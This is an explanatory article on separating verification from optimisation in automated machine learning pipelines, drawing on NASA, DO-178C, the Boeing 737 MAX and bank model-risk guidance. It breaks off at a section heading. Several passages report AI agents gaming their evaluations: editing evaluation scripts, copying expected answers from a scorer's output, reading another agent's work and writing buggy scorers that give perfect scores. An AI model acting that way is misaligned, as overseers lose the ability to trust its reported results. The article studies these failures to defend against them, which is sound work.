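# Independence of verification from optimisation in automated machine learning pipelines

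## What it means to separate verification from optimisation

Machine learning builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Suppose a company wants a program that finds complaints among customer messages. Staff label several thousand old messages as complaints or not, and a training procedure adjusts the program, called a model, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Many choices remain, such as what kind of model to use, how long to train it and how to clean up the text. An automated machine learning pipeline makes these choices by trial and error. It repeatedly proposes a candidate, trains it, scores it on labelled examples and keeps it only if it beats the best score so far. When the time or money runs out, the pipeline reports the best candidate and its score.

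*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) traces such pipelines back to programs like Auto-WEKA (2013), which searched jointly over learning algorithms and their settings. Those programs chose from a fixed set of options and could not change how they were scored. In newer pipelines, the proposals come from an agent, a language model that can read files, write code and run it. Fortune (2026) described one such loop, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left running for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up the training of a small language model. Karpathy then applied these changes to a larger model, outside the loop that had found them, and got an 11% speed-up.

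The complaints problem is a more modest example. The company gives an agent labelled messages to train on, 5,000 more to score with, and a scoring script in the same folder as everything else. Overnight, the agent tries 50 versions of the classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) and scores each one on the same 5,000 messages. In the morning, it reports the best version and its accuracy, and the company has to decide whether to believe that figure.

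### The two roles and the data they use

The *optimiser* is the program, agent or team that searches for a better model. (Engineers also use the word for the method that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training.) The *verifier* is the program, model, person or organisation that decides whether a result is accepted. To *certify* a result is to state, in a form others will rely on, that it meets its standard.

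Standards bodies use "certify" more narrowly. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for this kind of work, uses the term "attestation", which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces as a statement that someone has demonstrated "fulfilment of specified requirements". IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) defines certification as attestation by a third party. By that definition, the overnight agent cannot certify anything. The wider sense is more useful here, because people deploy, buy and publish based on accuracy figures that no third party has checked.

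Labelled data can do four different jobs in a pipeline:

- *Training data* are the examples the model learns from.
- A *search set* supplies the scores that guide the optimiser while it looks for better candidates.
- A *selection set* comes out once, after the search, to choose the final candidate.
- A *test set* serves only to report how good the chosen candidate is.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent built at Meta that keeps all four apart. The agent competes in data-science contests. Its designers put 80% of the available labels into training, 10% into search and 10% into selection, while the contest supplies the test set. Most writing on the subject uses "validation data" for both search and selection, as does the EU's AI Act. *Article 3* (European Commission) defines validation data as data for evaluating and tuning a system, and testing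 data as data for "an independent evaluation" of it. *Article 10* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act) requires developers of high-risk systems that learn from data to have training, validation and testing data.

How a data set is used matters more than what it is called. *AgentEvolver* (2026), which describes a self-modifying agent system, states the rule: "Feedback used for another revision becomes development evidence." This rule is easy to break by accident. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) clearly defines the task in terms of four objects: a starting artifact, an objective, a development evaluator that the agent may use freely, and a held-out evaluator that it may not use for exploring. But the system also consults the held-out evaluator whenever it considers promoting a candidate to "current best", and so uses it for selection.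 The overnight run has even less separation, since it uses the same 5,000 messages for search, selection and testing.

### The principle and its limits

Whatever searches for a result should not also certify it. More exactly, evidence that the optimiser produced, chose or could have altered is not enough to certify what it found. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) states this principle for software written by AI agents, under the heading "No self-certification". In its scheme, the builder's own tests help to develop the program but are not by themselves grounds for releasing it.

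An optimiser can still test its own work when verification is separate. It needs scores to guide its search, and a builder's tests can be good. Sion and April had a model write three small web services along with tests for them, five times each, and then ran those tests against 46 deliberately faulty versions. The tests caught 85% of the faults on average. A second session of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation, caught 95%. The builder's tests were useful, but they could not reveal which faults they had missed.

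A self-certified result can still be correct, as the builder's program was in all 15 of those runs. An independent verifier can also be wrong. If the second session's tests had decided whether to release the program, they would have blocked a correct one in 14 of the 15 runs. Six of those blocks came from a bug in the researchers' own test runner, which was found because the builder disputed the failures. Without the bug, the tests would still have blocked 8. A verifier therefore needs checking too, and the party it checks may be the first to notice its faults.

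Separation also cannot catch errors that arise when what people wrote down differs from what they want. If the company's staff have marked sarcastic complaints as praise, even a fully independent test will measure agreement with the wrong marks. Sion and April leave these errors to human approval.

How much separation is enough depends on the stakes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agent systems, describes an agent that writes a patch, generates the tests, summarises the results and certifies that they suffice, and calls the outcome "a polished form of self-attestation". It requires independence to be "meaningful" rather than perfect, and to grow with the consequences of the action. That seems right, though much depends on what counts as "meaningful".

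### Three routes to a false result

**Luck.** A score on 5,000 messages is partly chance, because a slightly different 5,000 would have given a slightly different figure. A loop that keeps whatever scores higher will therefore keep some candidates that were merely fortunate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens when no proposal is any better than the starting model and the errors in the scores are independent of one another. The first score is the record by default. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third a one-in-three chance of being the highest so far, and so on. With N proposals the expected number of "improvements" is

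1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals and 4.2 for 99. For the 50 versions of the overnight run it is about 3.5. An agent that achieved nothing at all would still hand over a log with three or four accepted changes and a rising curve.

Real loops will not match this count, because versions scored on the same messages tend to make errors on the same ones. Chen and colleagues note that if the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept nothing. Still, when noise helps to pick the winner, the winner's score tends to overstate its quality, by an amount that depends on how noisy the scores are and how many versions compete.

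A builder that writes its own tests checks the cases it thought of, so the program and its tests can share blind spots. Sion and April distinguish two ways this can happen. The builder may misread the specification and write both the program and the tests from that misreading, so that they agree but are both wrong. Or it may get the program right but test only part of it. Their experiment found only the second problem. One of the services had to recognise a repeated payment request from the same user to avoid charging twice. The builder implemented this correctly, but its tests never checked that the protection was tied to the user rather than the login session. A faulty version that tied it to the session passed every test.

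In machine learning, the blind spot is often in the *scoring code*, the program that turns a model's outputs into the reported number. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw agents write evaluation code with bugs that gave a perfect score whatever the data. No correctly scored candidate could then beat that result, which ruined the search. A less obvious error could easily occur overnight. Suppose the agent decides that very short messages, such as "refund now", are noise and writes a cleaning step that drops them from both training and scoring. The reported accuracy would not show how the classifier handles them.

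An optimiser that can edit the scoring code or access the answers can raise the score without changing the model. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested small open language models on three machine learning tasks, with an editable evaluation script in the workspace. The agents' instructions were to improve the metric and did not mention tampering. In half the runs, the agent tried to change how the evaluation computed or reported its result.

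Making the scoring code read-only does not by itself separate verification from optimisation. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had two commercial coding agents work on software that identifies Quranic verses in transcripts of recitations. Neither agent could change the scorer, but its failure report printed the expected answers, and OpenAI's Codex copied between 19 and 41 verse numbers into its program in each of three runs. Its error score was about a tenth of that of Anthropic's Claude Code, which copied none. The researchers then withheld the answers, set aside a test set, told both agents about it and isolated the runs from one another. The copying stopped, and Codex lost its large lead. On the central part of the task, however, Codex's new programs still did somewhat better than Claude's on the unseen data. The inflated score was therefore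 useless for verifying Codex's earlier programs, but it did not show that Codex was a poor optimiser.

Altering the measurement, unlike luck or blind spots, requires something like a motive. A program has a conflict of interest if a number decides what it keeps, or what its training rewarded, and if some of the actions open to it can move that number without improving the model. Anyone can check for both conditions by reading the rule for keeping candidates and listing the program's permissions, without a theory of the program's motives. Askarbekuly and colleagues found that one Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, and that Claude had twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. Nobody had forbidden either action, and they write that none of it "required adversarial intent". The conditions do not guarantee the behaviour,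 as Claude's clean programs show, but someone who saw only the scores could not have told the two agents apart.

Sion and April point out that a verifier rewarded for passing results has the same incentive as the builder, no matter how separate its code is.

### Four things that can be independent

The term "independent" is vague unless the writer specifies what is independent of what. In a pipeline, it can describe the data, the code, the judgement or the organisation, and a system may have one kind of independence without the others.

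Independence of data means that the reported score comes from examples that played no part in search or selection. This keeps lucky results on the examples used for selection from inflating the score. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of AI systems that their makers describe as self-improving, and found that 60% tested the result on tasks that had not also been used to choose it. In a smaller random sample coded by hand, the share was 45%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since the hand coding proved far more accurate than the AI-assisted first pass.

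When the scoring code is independent, the optimiser can neither change the scorer nor record its own score. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that searches for faster ways to compute the stable shape of a molecule. The agent may edit the one file that holds the algorithm. It has access to the thresholds a solution must meet, but only a separate evaluator determines whether a solution meets them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues state a similar rule for Meta's research agent: "Agents never self-report metrics."

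Judgement is harder to separate, because it is a matter of degree. Chen and colleagues quantify this with λ, the share of the search grader's systematic bias, such as favouring long answers, that the final grader also has. On average, the measured improvement differs from the true one by λ times the amount by which the search increased the bias. The final grader corrects this error completely when λ is zero and not at all when λ is one, which is the case when the same grader is used in the same way. Using a final grader from a different company does not guarantee a low λ, since models from different companies can share a bias. For the complaints classifier, the concern is mostly whether the staff's marks are sound. Shared bias matters more when the output is a summary or an essay and the grader is a language model, which may also favour its own writing.

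Organisational independence concerns who appoints, sets up and pays the verifier, and who can switch it off. Sion and April adapt it from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that requires technical, managerial and financial independence. For agents, managerial independence means that the builder's loop must not start, configure or stop the verifier. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, any more than firms can audit their own accounts. Its authors have a stake in that conclusion because they propose an evaluation method to fill the gap, but the comparison with auditing, which has detailed rules on independence, is still reasonable.

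None of these can replace another. If the company moved its scoring script to a machine the agent could not reach, the best of 50 scores would still be inflated by luck as much as before. If it used 5,000 fresh messages for the final test but left the script in the agent's folder, the final score would no longer benefit from that luck, but the agent could still rewrite it.

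## Deciding which duties to separate: practice in safety engineering and banking

A clerk who approves payments, holds the chequebook, writes up the ledger and checks it against the bank statement can steal from the company and still make the books agree. Accountants prevent this with *separation of duties*, the rule that no single party may carry out, record and approve the same transaction. Usually, one person authorises a transaction, another holds the asset, a third records what happened, and a fourth reconciles the record with the asset. This also catches honest mistakes, because one person's error tends to show up as a mismatch in someone else's work.

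In the complaints company's overnight run, the agent holds the 5,000 labelled messages, decides which version to keep, writes the scores in the log and makes any comparison of the log with the model before morning. The company could give each of these four jobs to someone else, but it would have to pay them, and some of the separations would give it little protection. Spaceflight, aviation and banking have all had to decide which separations are worth paying for.

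### The accountants' rule in a computer system

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned the rule into a design for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses care more about preventing improper changes to data than about keeping secrets, the main concern of military computer security. In their design, users can change important data only by running an approved program, which Clark and Wilson call a transformation procedure. Someone first certifies that the procedure always leaves the data in a valid state. The system then enforces a list of who may run which procedure on which data.

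Anyone allowed to certify a procedure must not be allowed to run it. Otherwise, a programmer could approve a payment program with an exploitable flaw and then take advantage of it.

In the pipeline, the scoring script corresponds to the transformation procedure, and the log of scores is the data it protects. The agent may run the script but may not edit it or approve changes to it, and it can write to the log only by running the script. The rule also applies to the engineer who approves the script. If that engineer enters a hand-built classifier in the same contest, someone else should approve the script.

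Clark and Wilson knew that this protection fails if the people involved conspire, and suggested choosing them at random to make a conspiracy riskier. With programs, it can fail without a conspiracy, because even independently written ones can fail on the same inputs. The design also controls only permissions, so a certifier who does not understand the procedure, or who will lose a bonus if it fails certification, still satisfies the rule.

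### Three kinds of independence, and NASA's use of them

Engineers who check critical software have also tried to address the certifier's knowledge and incentives. Their standard, IEEE 1012, covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. The current edition came out in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). An annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) sets out the three kinds of independence that Sion and April borrowed for software agents.

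Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the problem and did not help develop the software. It is meant to catch subtle errors that people close to the work overlook. Checkers should also have their own test tools or, where separate tools would cost too much, test the shared ones first, since a faulty shared tool can hide the same error from both developers and checkers.

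Under managerial independence, a separate organisation does the checking and decides what to examine, how and when. It sends its findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. This prevents the developers from steering the checkers towards the strongest parts of the system or softening bad findings before managers see them.

Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget. If they did, they could easily cut spending on checking when a project ran late and money was short.

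IEEE describes five common ways to combine the three kinds of independence. The strictest, the "classical" form, has all three in full. In the "modified" form, the checkers have their own staff and budget but report to the main contractor, which is also building some or all of the system. In the "integrated" form, they are independent in management and money but work beside the developers so that problems get fixed quickly, which makes their view somewhat less fresh. The "internal" form uses the developer's own employees, preferably ones who did not work on the product, and weakens all three kinds of independence. In the "embedded" form, the developer's employees mainly check that the developers are following procedure, and little independence of any kind remains. If a colleague of the engineer who set up the overnight run checked the results, that would be the internal form at best.

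NASA uses something close to the classical form. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), a report by the NASA Office of Inspector General, traces the programme to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Two years later, the National Research Council found that the company that had developed the shuttle's software had also verified it. The council recommended giving verification to bodies outside both the shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed and flew the shuttle. According to NASA's *About IV&V*, the agency set up a dedicated facility in West Virginia in 1993.

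According to NASA's *IV&V Organization*, the director of the agency's independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme reports to the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance, not to any of the projects the programme examines. Its funding also comes from outside those projects' budgets. A project that wants less checking than the rules require must justify the request in writing. An advisory board reviews the request, and the safety chief makes the final decision under NASA's *SWE-223*.

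NASA's separate budget for independent verification kept projects from taking the money, but it did not ensure that there was enough or that the verifiers spent it well. In the 2014 fiscal year, NASA identified 17 projects that warranted independent verification but could pay for only 13. The other four had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it. The Inspector General also found that about a third of the previous year's $37.5 million budget had gone on buildings and running the programme, including upkeep of a building that NASA did not own.

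It is hard to tell how much the programme has improved safety, because prevented accidents are difficult to count. *About IV&V* credits the programme with contributing to a better safety record, but this is the programme's own account. The case for NASA's arrangement rests more on removing a conflict of interest than on any measured drop in failures.

### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators ask for independence in only some tasks. The main guidance for software on commercial aircraft is DO-178C, published in 2011. According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, compliance with its predecessor had been the primary route to approval for about two decades. Manufacturers first assess how a software failure would affect the aircraft, and this determines which of five levels the software belongs to. Every level except the lowest has a list of objectives, such as showing that the code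 meets its requirements. European rules treat DO-178C as one acceptable way to gain approval. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a manufacturer that uses it should meet every objective for the software's level.

For some objectives, someone other than the developer of the item must do the checking, or a tool must do the equivalent. Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for testing such software, gives these figures for the three highest levels:

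| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |

Other published counts differ by a few objectives but show the same pattern. From level A to level C, the total number of objectives falls by about an eighth, while the number requiring independence falls by three-quarters. Less critical software gets nearly all the same checks, but the developers may do most of them themselves. Most of the independent objectives left at level C concern quality assurance, which checks whether the team followed its own plans.

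A company with a low-stakes classifier could follow the same pattern. It would still set aside a test set, freeze the scoring script and keep a log, but the engineer who ran the agent could do all three.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case of a regulator delegating checks to the builder. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to examine every part of every design, and the law allows it to delegate. Boeing therefore selected and paid its own employees to review and approve much of the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. A new software function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

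The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff to whom the FAA had delegated checks. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later published a 2016 Boeing survey in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of the delegated reviewers who answered, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure.

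Boeing had also made MCAS considerably more powerful after early flight tests. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. The FAA's information was out of date partly because Boeing left information out of its documents and partly because FAA staff did not pass on what they knew.

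Delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and respond correctly. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, pointed out that the FAA's guidance allowed such assumptions and didn't clearly explain how to account for several alarms going off at once. An outside reviewer following the same guidance could have approved the same assessment. The software also did what its requirements specified, so it would probably have passed a more independent test against those requirements.

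In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals manufacturers choose for this work and barred manufacturers from interfering with them. In IEEE 1012's terms, the work is still internal verification, but with somewhat more managerial independence than before.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose on their investments. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks), described how to check these models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, widely known as SR 11-7. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and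 influence.

Boeing's delegated reviewers show why competence, incentives and influence all matter. They knew the aircraft well, so competence was not the obvious weakness. Their incentives were poor because they worked for the company whose design they were approving. Influence is harder to judge from the outside, but the regulators suggest looking for actual cases in which validation led someone to change a model or its use. The same test works for an automated pipeline. If a verifier has reviewed 200 candidates and rejected none, either the optimiser is producing very good candidates or the verifier is ineffective.

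Under the 2011 guidance, the people who validate a model should generally be people who did not build it, do not use it, and have no stake in the result. It excluded users because they seldom object to errors in their favour. The complaints company has the same problem if the manager who will get credit for the classifier also reviews its accuracy. Developers and users could still do some of the validation work, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did additional checks.

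On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies kept effective challenge and the call for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but they left out of the section on validation the advice that validators should be people who did not build the model. They write instead that quality depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises it.

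This goes further than the 2011 guidance but does not reverse it, since that guidance already described independence as a means to an end. It is sensible advice for a bank, because a close colleague who checks carefully is more useful than a separate department that approves everything. It is less helpful to an outsider deciding whether to believe a reported figure, who can find out who the validator works for but can rarely see how thorough the validator was.

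The guidance is also weaker than a requirement. Supervisors do not criticise banks simply for departing from it, but they can criticise them for unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents, because both are new and changing quickly. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about them. If a large bank ran the overnight search today, the guidance could well apply to the finished classifier, which is an ordinary statistical model, but not to the agent that built and scored it.

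### The cost of independence, and when to pay it

Separation costs money because the verifier repeats some of the builder's work. It must learn the problem, set up its own tools and re-run tests that may already have passed. It also starts out knowing less than the builder. A validator new to the complaints data may mark "cheers for nothing" as praise, when an engineer who has spent months with the data knows it is a complaint. A less informed verifier can also raise false alarms, as the second session's tests did in Sion and April's experiment.

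The standards already allow for much of this objection. IEEE 1012 permits internal verification where staff knowledge matters more than objectivity, and the 2011 bank guidance describes the developer as an important source of information, but never one to rely on alone. A verifier can therefore question the builder at length and use the builder's tests as a starting point. The builder can also dispute the findings but should not make the final decision on them. One such dispute exposed the bug in Sion and April's test runner.

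All these fields also scale independence to the harm a mistake could do. NASA requires it for its highest-priority projects, for some in the next category, and for any others its safety chief selects. DO-178C sets the required independence by level, and the bank regulators ask for more rigorous review of models that matter more to the business. IEEE gives an example scale from 1 to 4 that combines the size of the harm with its likelihood, and notes that regulations generally call for the classical form of independence at level 4.

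If the complaints classifier only sorts the inbox and staff still read every message, its mistakes are frequent but nearly harmless, which is about level 2 on IEEE's scale. If the company instead closes every message the classifier does not mark as a complaint, without reading it, mistakes can be more serious. Some messages are about appliances that overheat, and missing one could lead to a permanent injury. Even if such cases came up only occasionally, this use would be level 3, for which IEEE considers the modified form suitable, with separate staff and a separate budget.

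The table below gives one way to divide the duties in each case.

| Who may edit | Low stakes: staff read every message | High stakes: the company closes some messages unread |
|---|---|---|
| The data splits | The engineer running the project, before the search starts. The agent may not change them. | A validator outside the project team, who draws the test set and keeps its labels. Neither the agent nor the engineer can see them. |
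| The scoring code | The same engineer. The agent may run it but not edit it. | The validator. The engineer may propose changes, a second person approves them, and the system logs each one. |
| The candidates | The agent and the engineer. | The agent and the engineer, until they submit a final version. The validator never edits a candidate. |
| The final report | The scoring script fills in the figures. The agent may draft the commentary, and the engineer signs it. | The validator, who sends it to the engineer and the deciding manager at the same time. The engineer may attach objections but not change it. |

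When the stakes are low, one engineer does almost everything. The important separation is between that engineer and the agent, and it requires little more than setting some file permissions and copying the test set elsewhere. The engineer's own optimism could still mislead the company, but that risk seems acceptable when staff will read every message anyway.

The high-stakes column adds a validator who has no stake in the classifier and is not allowed to improve it. A validator who repairs a candidate becomes one of its builders, and someone else then has to check the repair. The validator can still report a fault, such as the classifier missing sarcasm, and leave the engineer to fix it.

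Someone also has to decide which column applies, and it should not be the engineer or the agent, because a builder that rates the stakes of its own work also decides how much scrutiny that work gets. Boeing rated the stakes for MCAS itself, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that it had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. At NASA, only the safety chief can reduce a project's checking. The company's decision also holds only while the classifier is used in the way the decision assumed. If a manager decides six months later to stop reading the messages the classifier has cleared, the accuracy figure the engineer signed will still be on file, but nobody outside the project will have checked it.

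## Using different data to search, to select and to report

The overnight agent scored 50 versions of the complaints classifier on the same 5,000 messages and reported the highest score. Suppose each version would get 90% of messages right in the long run. Their scores would still differ by luck, and the highest would probably be above 90%.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

How far above 90% depends on how much luck a single score contains. Statisticians measure this with the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy. For a true accuracy of 90% and 5,000 messages, it is

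√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.0042,

or 0.42 percentage points. If the company had picked one version before seeing any scores, that version's score would have been about as likely to fall below 90% as above it. But the agent picks after seeing all 50. If the versions' errors are independent of one another, the scores form a bell curve around 90%, and the highest of 50 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the centre. The winner therefore looks about 0.95 points better than it is. With only 500 messages, the standard error is 1.34 points and the winner looks about 3 points too good.

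| Equally good versions tried | Average excess in the winner's score, 5,000 messages | Average excess, 500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 points | 2 points |
| 50 | 0.95 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.35 points | 4 points |

The number of messages affects the excess more than the number of versions does. On 5,000 messages, trying 1,000 versions instead of 50 adds less than half a point to the excess, while scoring on only 500 messages triples it. These figures assume that the versions are fixed in advance. If an agent uses earlier scores to shape each attempt, the excess has to be calculated with the separate bounds that statisticians have derived for repeated queries.

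The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic, because the agent trains every version on the same data and may change only a line or two between attempts. Luck that all the versions share, such as an unusual number of easy messages, moves every score together, so only luck specific to one version can affect which version wins.

For a yes-or-no classifier, the company can gauge this by counting how often two versions give different answers. Two versions with 90% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on 18% of messages. The amount by which the winner's score is too high is proportional to the square root of this disagreement rate. If the overnight versions disagree on 4.5% of messages, a quarter as many, the winner looks about 0.5 points too good instead of 0.95. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports a related effect among image classifiers, which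 are so alike that researchers can reuse a test set for longer without being misled.

In practice, some versions are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real and the excess is usually smaller. However, a worse version can also score higher than a better one by luck, so the company may get the wrong classifier as well as the wrong number.

A test set corrects the winner's inflated score. In the example, the winner would score 90% on average on 5,000 new messages, whatever it scored overnight. A selection set is meant to improve the choice of winner. The company re-scores the leading few versions on messages the search never used and keeps the best. But if five finalists were equally good, the top score among them on 5,000 messages would again be about half a point too high, so the selection score is not a fair estimate of accuracy either. A full separation therefore needs three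 sets of data in addition to the training data, one each for searching, selecting and reporting.

### Nested cross-validation

Medical researchers often have too few patients to set aside three sets, so they use cross-validation instead. This divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats the process until each part has been used for scoring. The average of the ten scores is a reasonable estimate of a single model's performance. Researchers have also used cross-validation to choose among many models, and *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* describes a tendency to report the selected model's cross-validation score as its performance.

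Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested this habit on random data in which the two classes did not differ, so that no classifier could really do better than guessing. They tuned classifiers to get the lowest cross-validation error and then measured the true error on new data. The cross-validation error was considerably too optimistic. They also tested a nested version, which the statistician Stone had already described under another name. It works as follows:

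1. Divide the data into ten parts and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other nine, using cross-validation within them to choose a winner.
3. Score that winner on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been the one set aside, and average the ten scores.

In nested cross-validation, the data set aside for scoring plays no role in choosing the model it scores, and this removed nearly all the bias. An ordinary train/test split also avoids the bias if the search never uses the test portion. In simulations on pure noise, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that both methods gave chance-level accuracy at every sample size. The main advantage of nesting over a single split is that it makes better use of scarce data.

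An agent would need ten overnight runs instead of one. Each run would have to start without the agent's notes from the others, because those notes could describe messages the new run is not supposed to have seen. The average across runs would also measure the search procedure rather than a particular classifier, since each run may choose a different one. A company with thousands of labelled messages can more easily set some aside once.

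Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argued that low variance in selection scores matters at least as much as unbiasedness, meaning being correct on average, which researchers had prized. A search can choose poorly by exploiting random variation in the scores, just as training can exploit quirks in its examples.

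### How often tuning picks the wrong candidate

Cawley and Talbot showed on synthetic data that validation scores could keep improving while test scores got worse, but they had less evidence from real data. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for this problem in the published records of seven earlier studies. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as how fast a model learns. Programs that tune them keep the settings with the best validation score so far.

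*Overtuning* is the amount by which the final choice is worse, in true error, than the best of the earlier front-runners. For example, a search might have three front-runners in turn, each with a better validation score than the last, with true error rates of 12%, 10% and 11%. Overtuning is then one percentage point, the difference between 11% and 10%. The best available gain was two points, from 12% to 10%, so the search lost half of it. Schneider and colleagues call this fraction relative overtuning. If it is above 1, the final choice is worse than the settings the search started with.

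About 60% of runs had no overtuning. Roughly 30% lost at least a tenth of the available gain, and 10% lost more than all of it. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score, because the fraction lost is meaningless when the gain is close to zero. One study had almost no overtuning, while in at least two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

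Small data sets were part of the reason. In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of any overtuning. Scoring each candidate by five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, instead of on a single held-out portion of the data, cut the odds by more than a third. Longer searches raised the odds, though the increase levelled off.

For someone deciding whether to believe a reported 90.95%, the main issue is the gap between validation score and true performance, which a search can produce without any overtuning. Schneider and colleagues consider this gap a side issue because tuning uses the validation score only to rank candidates, which is reasonable for someone who only wants a good model.

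### What separation did for Meta's research agent

AIRA2, the Meta research agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe, combines all these separations. Its designers split the data once, at random, into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for selection, and use the same split for every candidate and every run. In the main set-up, eight agents work in parallel. Each receives the labelled training data, but not the labels of the search set.

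Each agent submits its finished candidate programs to a central controller. The controller runs each program in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files, and scores it on the search set. The agent receives only the score. The controller uses the scores to decide which candidates the agents modify or combine next. When time runs out, it chooses the final candidate by its score on the selection set, which was not used in the search. The contest's own test data then determine how the candidate ranks against human entrants.

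To find out how much this arrangement helped, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran the system without it. In that version, agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, as in earlier research agents. Both versions entered 30 contests. The results are percentile ranks, roughly the share of human entrants that the agent beat:

| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
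| With separate evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| With agents scoring themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |

These figures come from the paper's results table and imply gains of 15.0 and 19.7 points, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points on each entry. The paper's text gives gains of 13.0 and 18.4 and does not explain the difference. The effect is large either way, and the self-scoring agents did not improve with two more days of work.

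Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the self-scoring agents' earlier decline came from noisy and inconsistent scoring, rather than from gradual overfitting to the validation data. The agents had compared scores from different splits, some of which gave high scores by luck, and some of their scoring programs had bugs. To test for overfitting, the researchers chose AIRA2's final candidate on the search set, which it had been optimising against for up to three days. If AIRA2 had been memorising quirks of that set, the test results of candidates chosen this way should have got worse over time. Instead, they kept improving and were nearly as good as those of candidates chosen on the untouched selection set. The researchers add that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

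This suggests that the separate selection set contributed little to the gain. Most of it must have come from the fixed split, the hidden labels and the outside scoring, but AIRA2's designers removed all three together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The result is also not an argument against a separate test set, because both versions were ranked on contest data that neither had used, and without those data nobody could have seen that the self-scoring agents had stopped improving.

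Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) suggest in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* that an agent is better at identifying its best candidate when it keeps using the same validation method. They ran a coding agent on 29 such contests for 24 hours and compared the candidate with the best validation score, as reported by the agent, with the one that did best on the test data. The gap was 6.8 percentile points when the agent made many independent attempts, each with its own validation method, and 1.9 when it worked in one long session, where it could keep using the same method. The best candidates were about equally good in both cases, but the agent was better at identifying them in the long session. Some gap would remain under any method, since the candidate with the best test result has probably also had some luck.

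However, changing the validation split between candidates is not always harmful. Schneider and colleagues found that redrawing it at random for each candidate slightly increased overtuning overall. But in one common set-up, with a single held-out portion and a measure of how well the model ranks examples, redrawing reduced overtuning and led to better final choices. Meta's self-scoring agents not only redrew splits but also devised their own scoring methods, sometimes with mistakes, which may have been the more serious fault.

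### When the search data are too few

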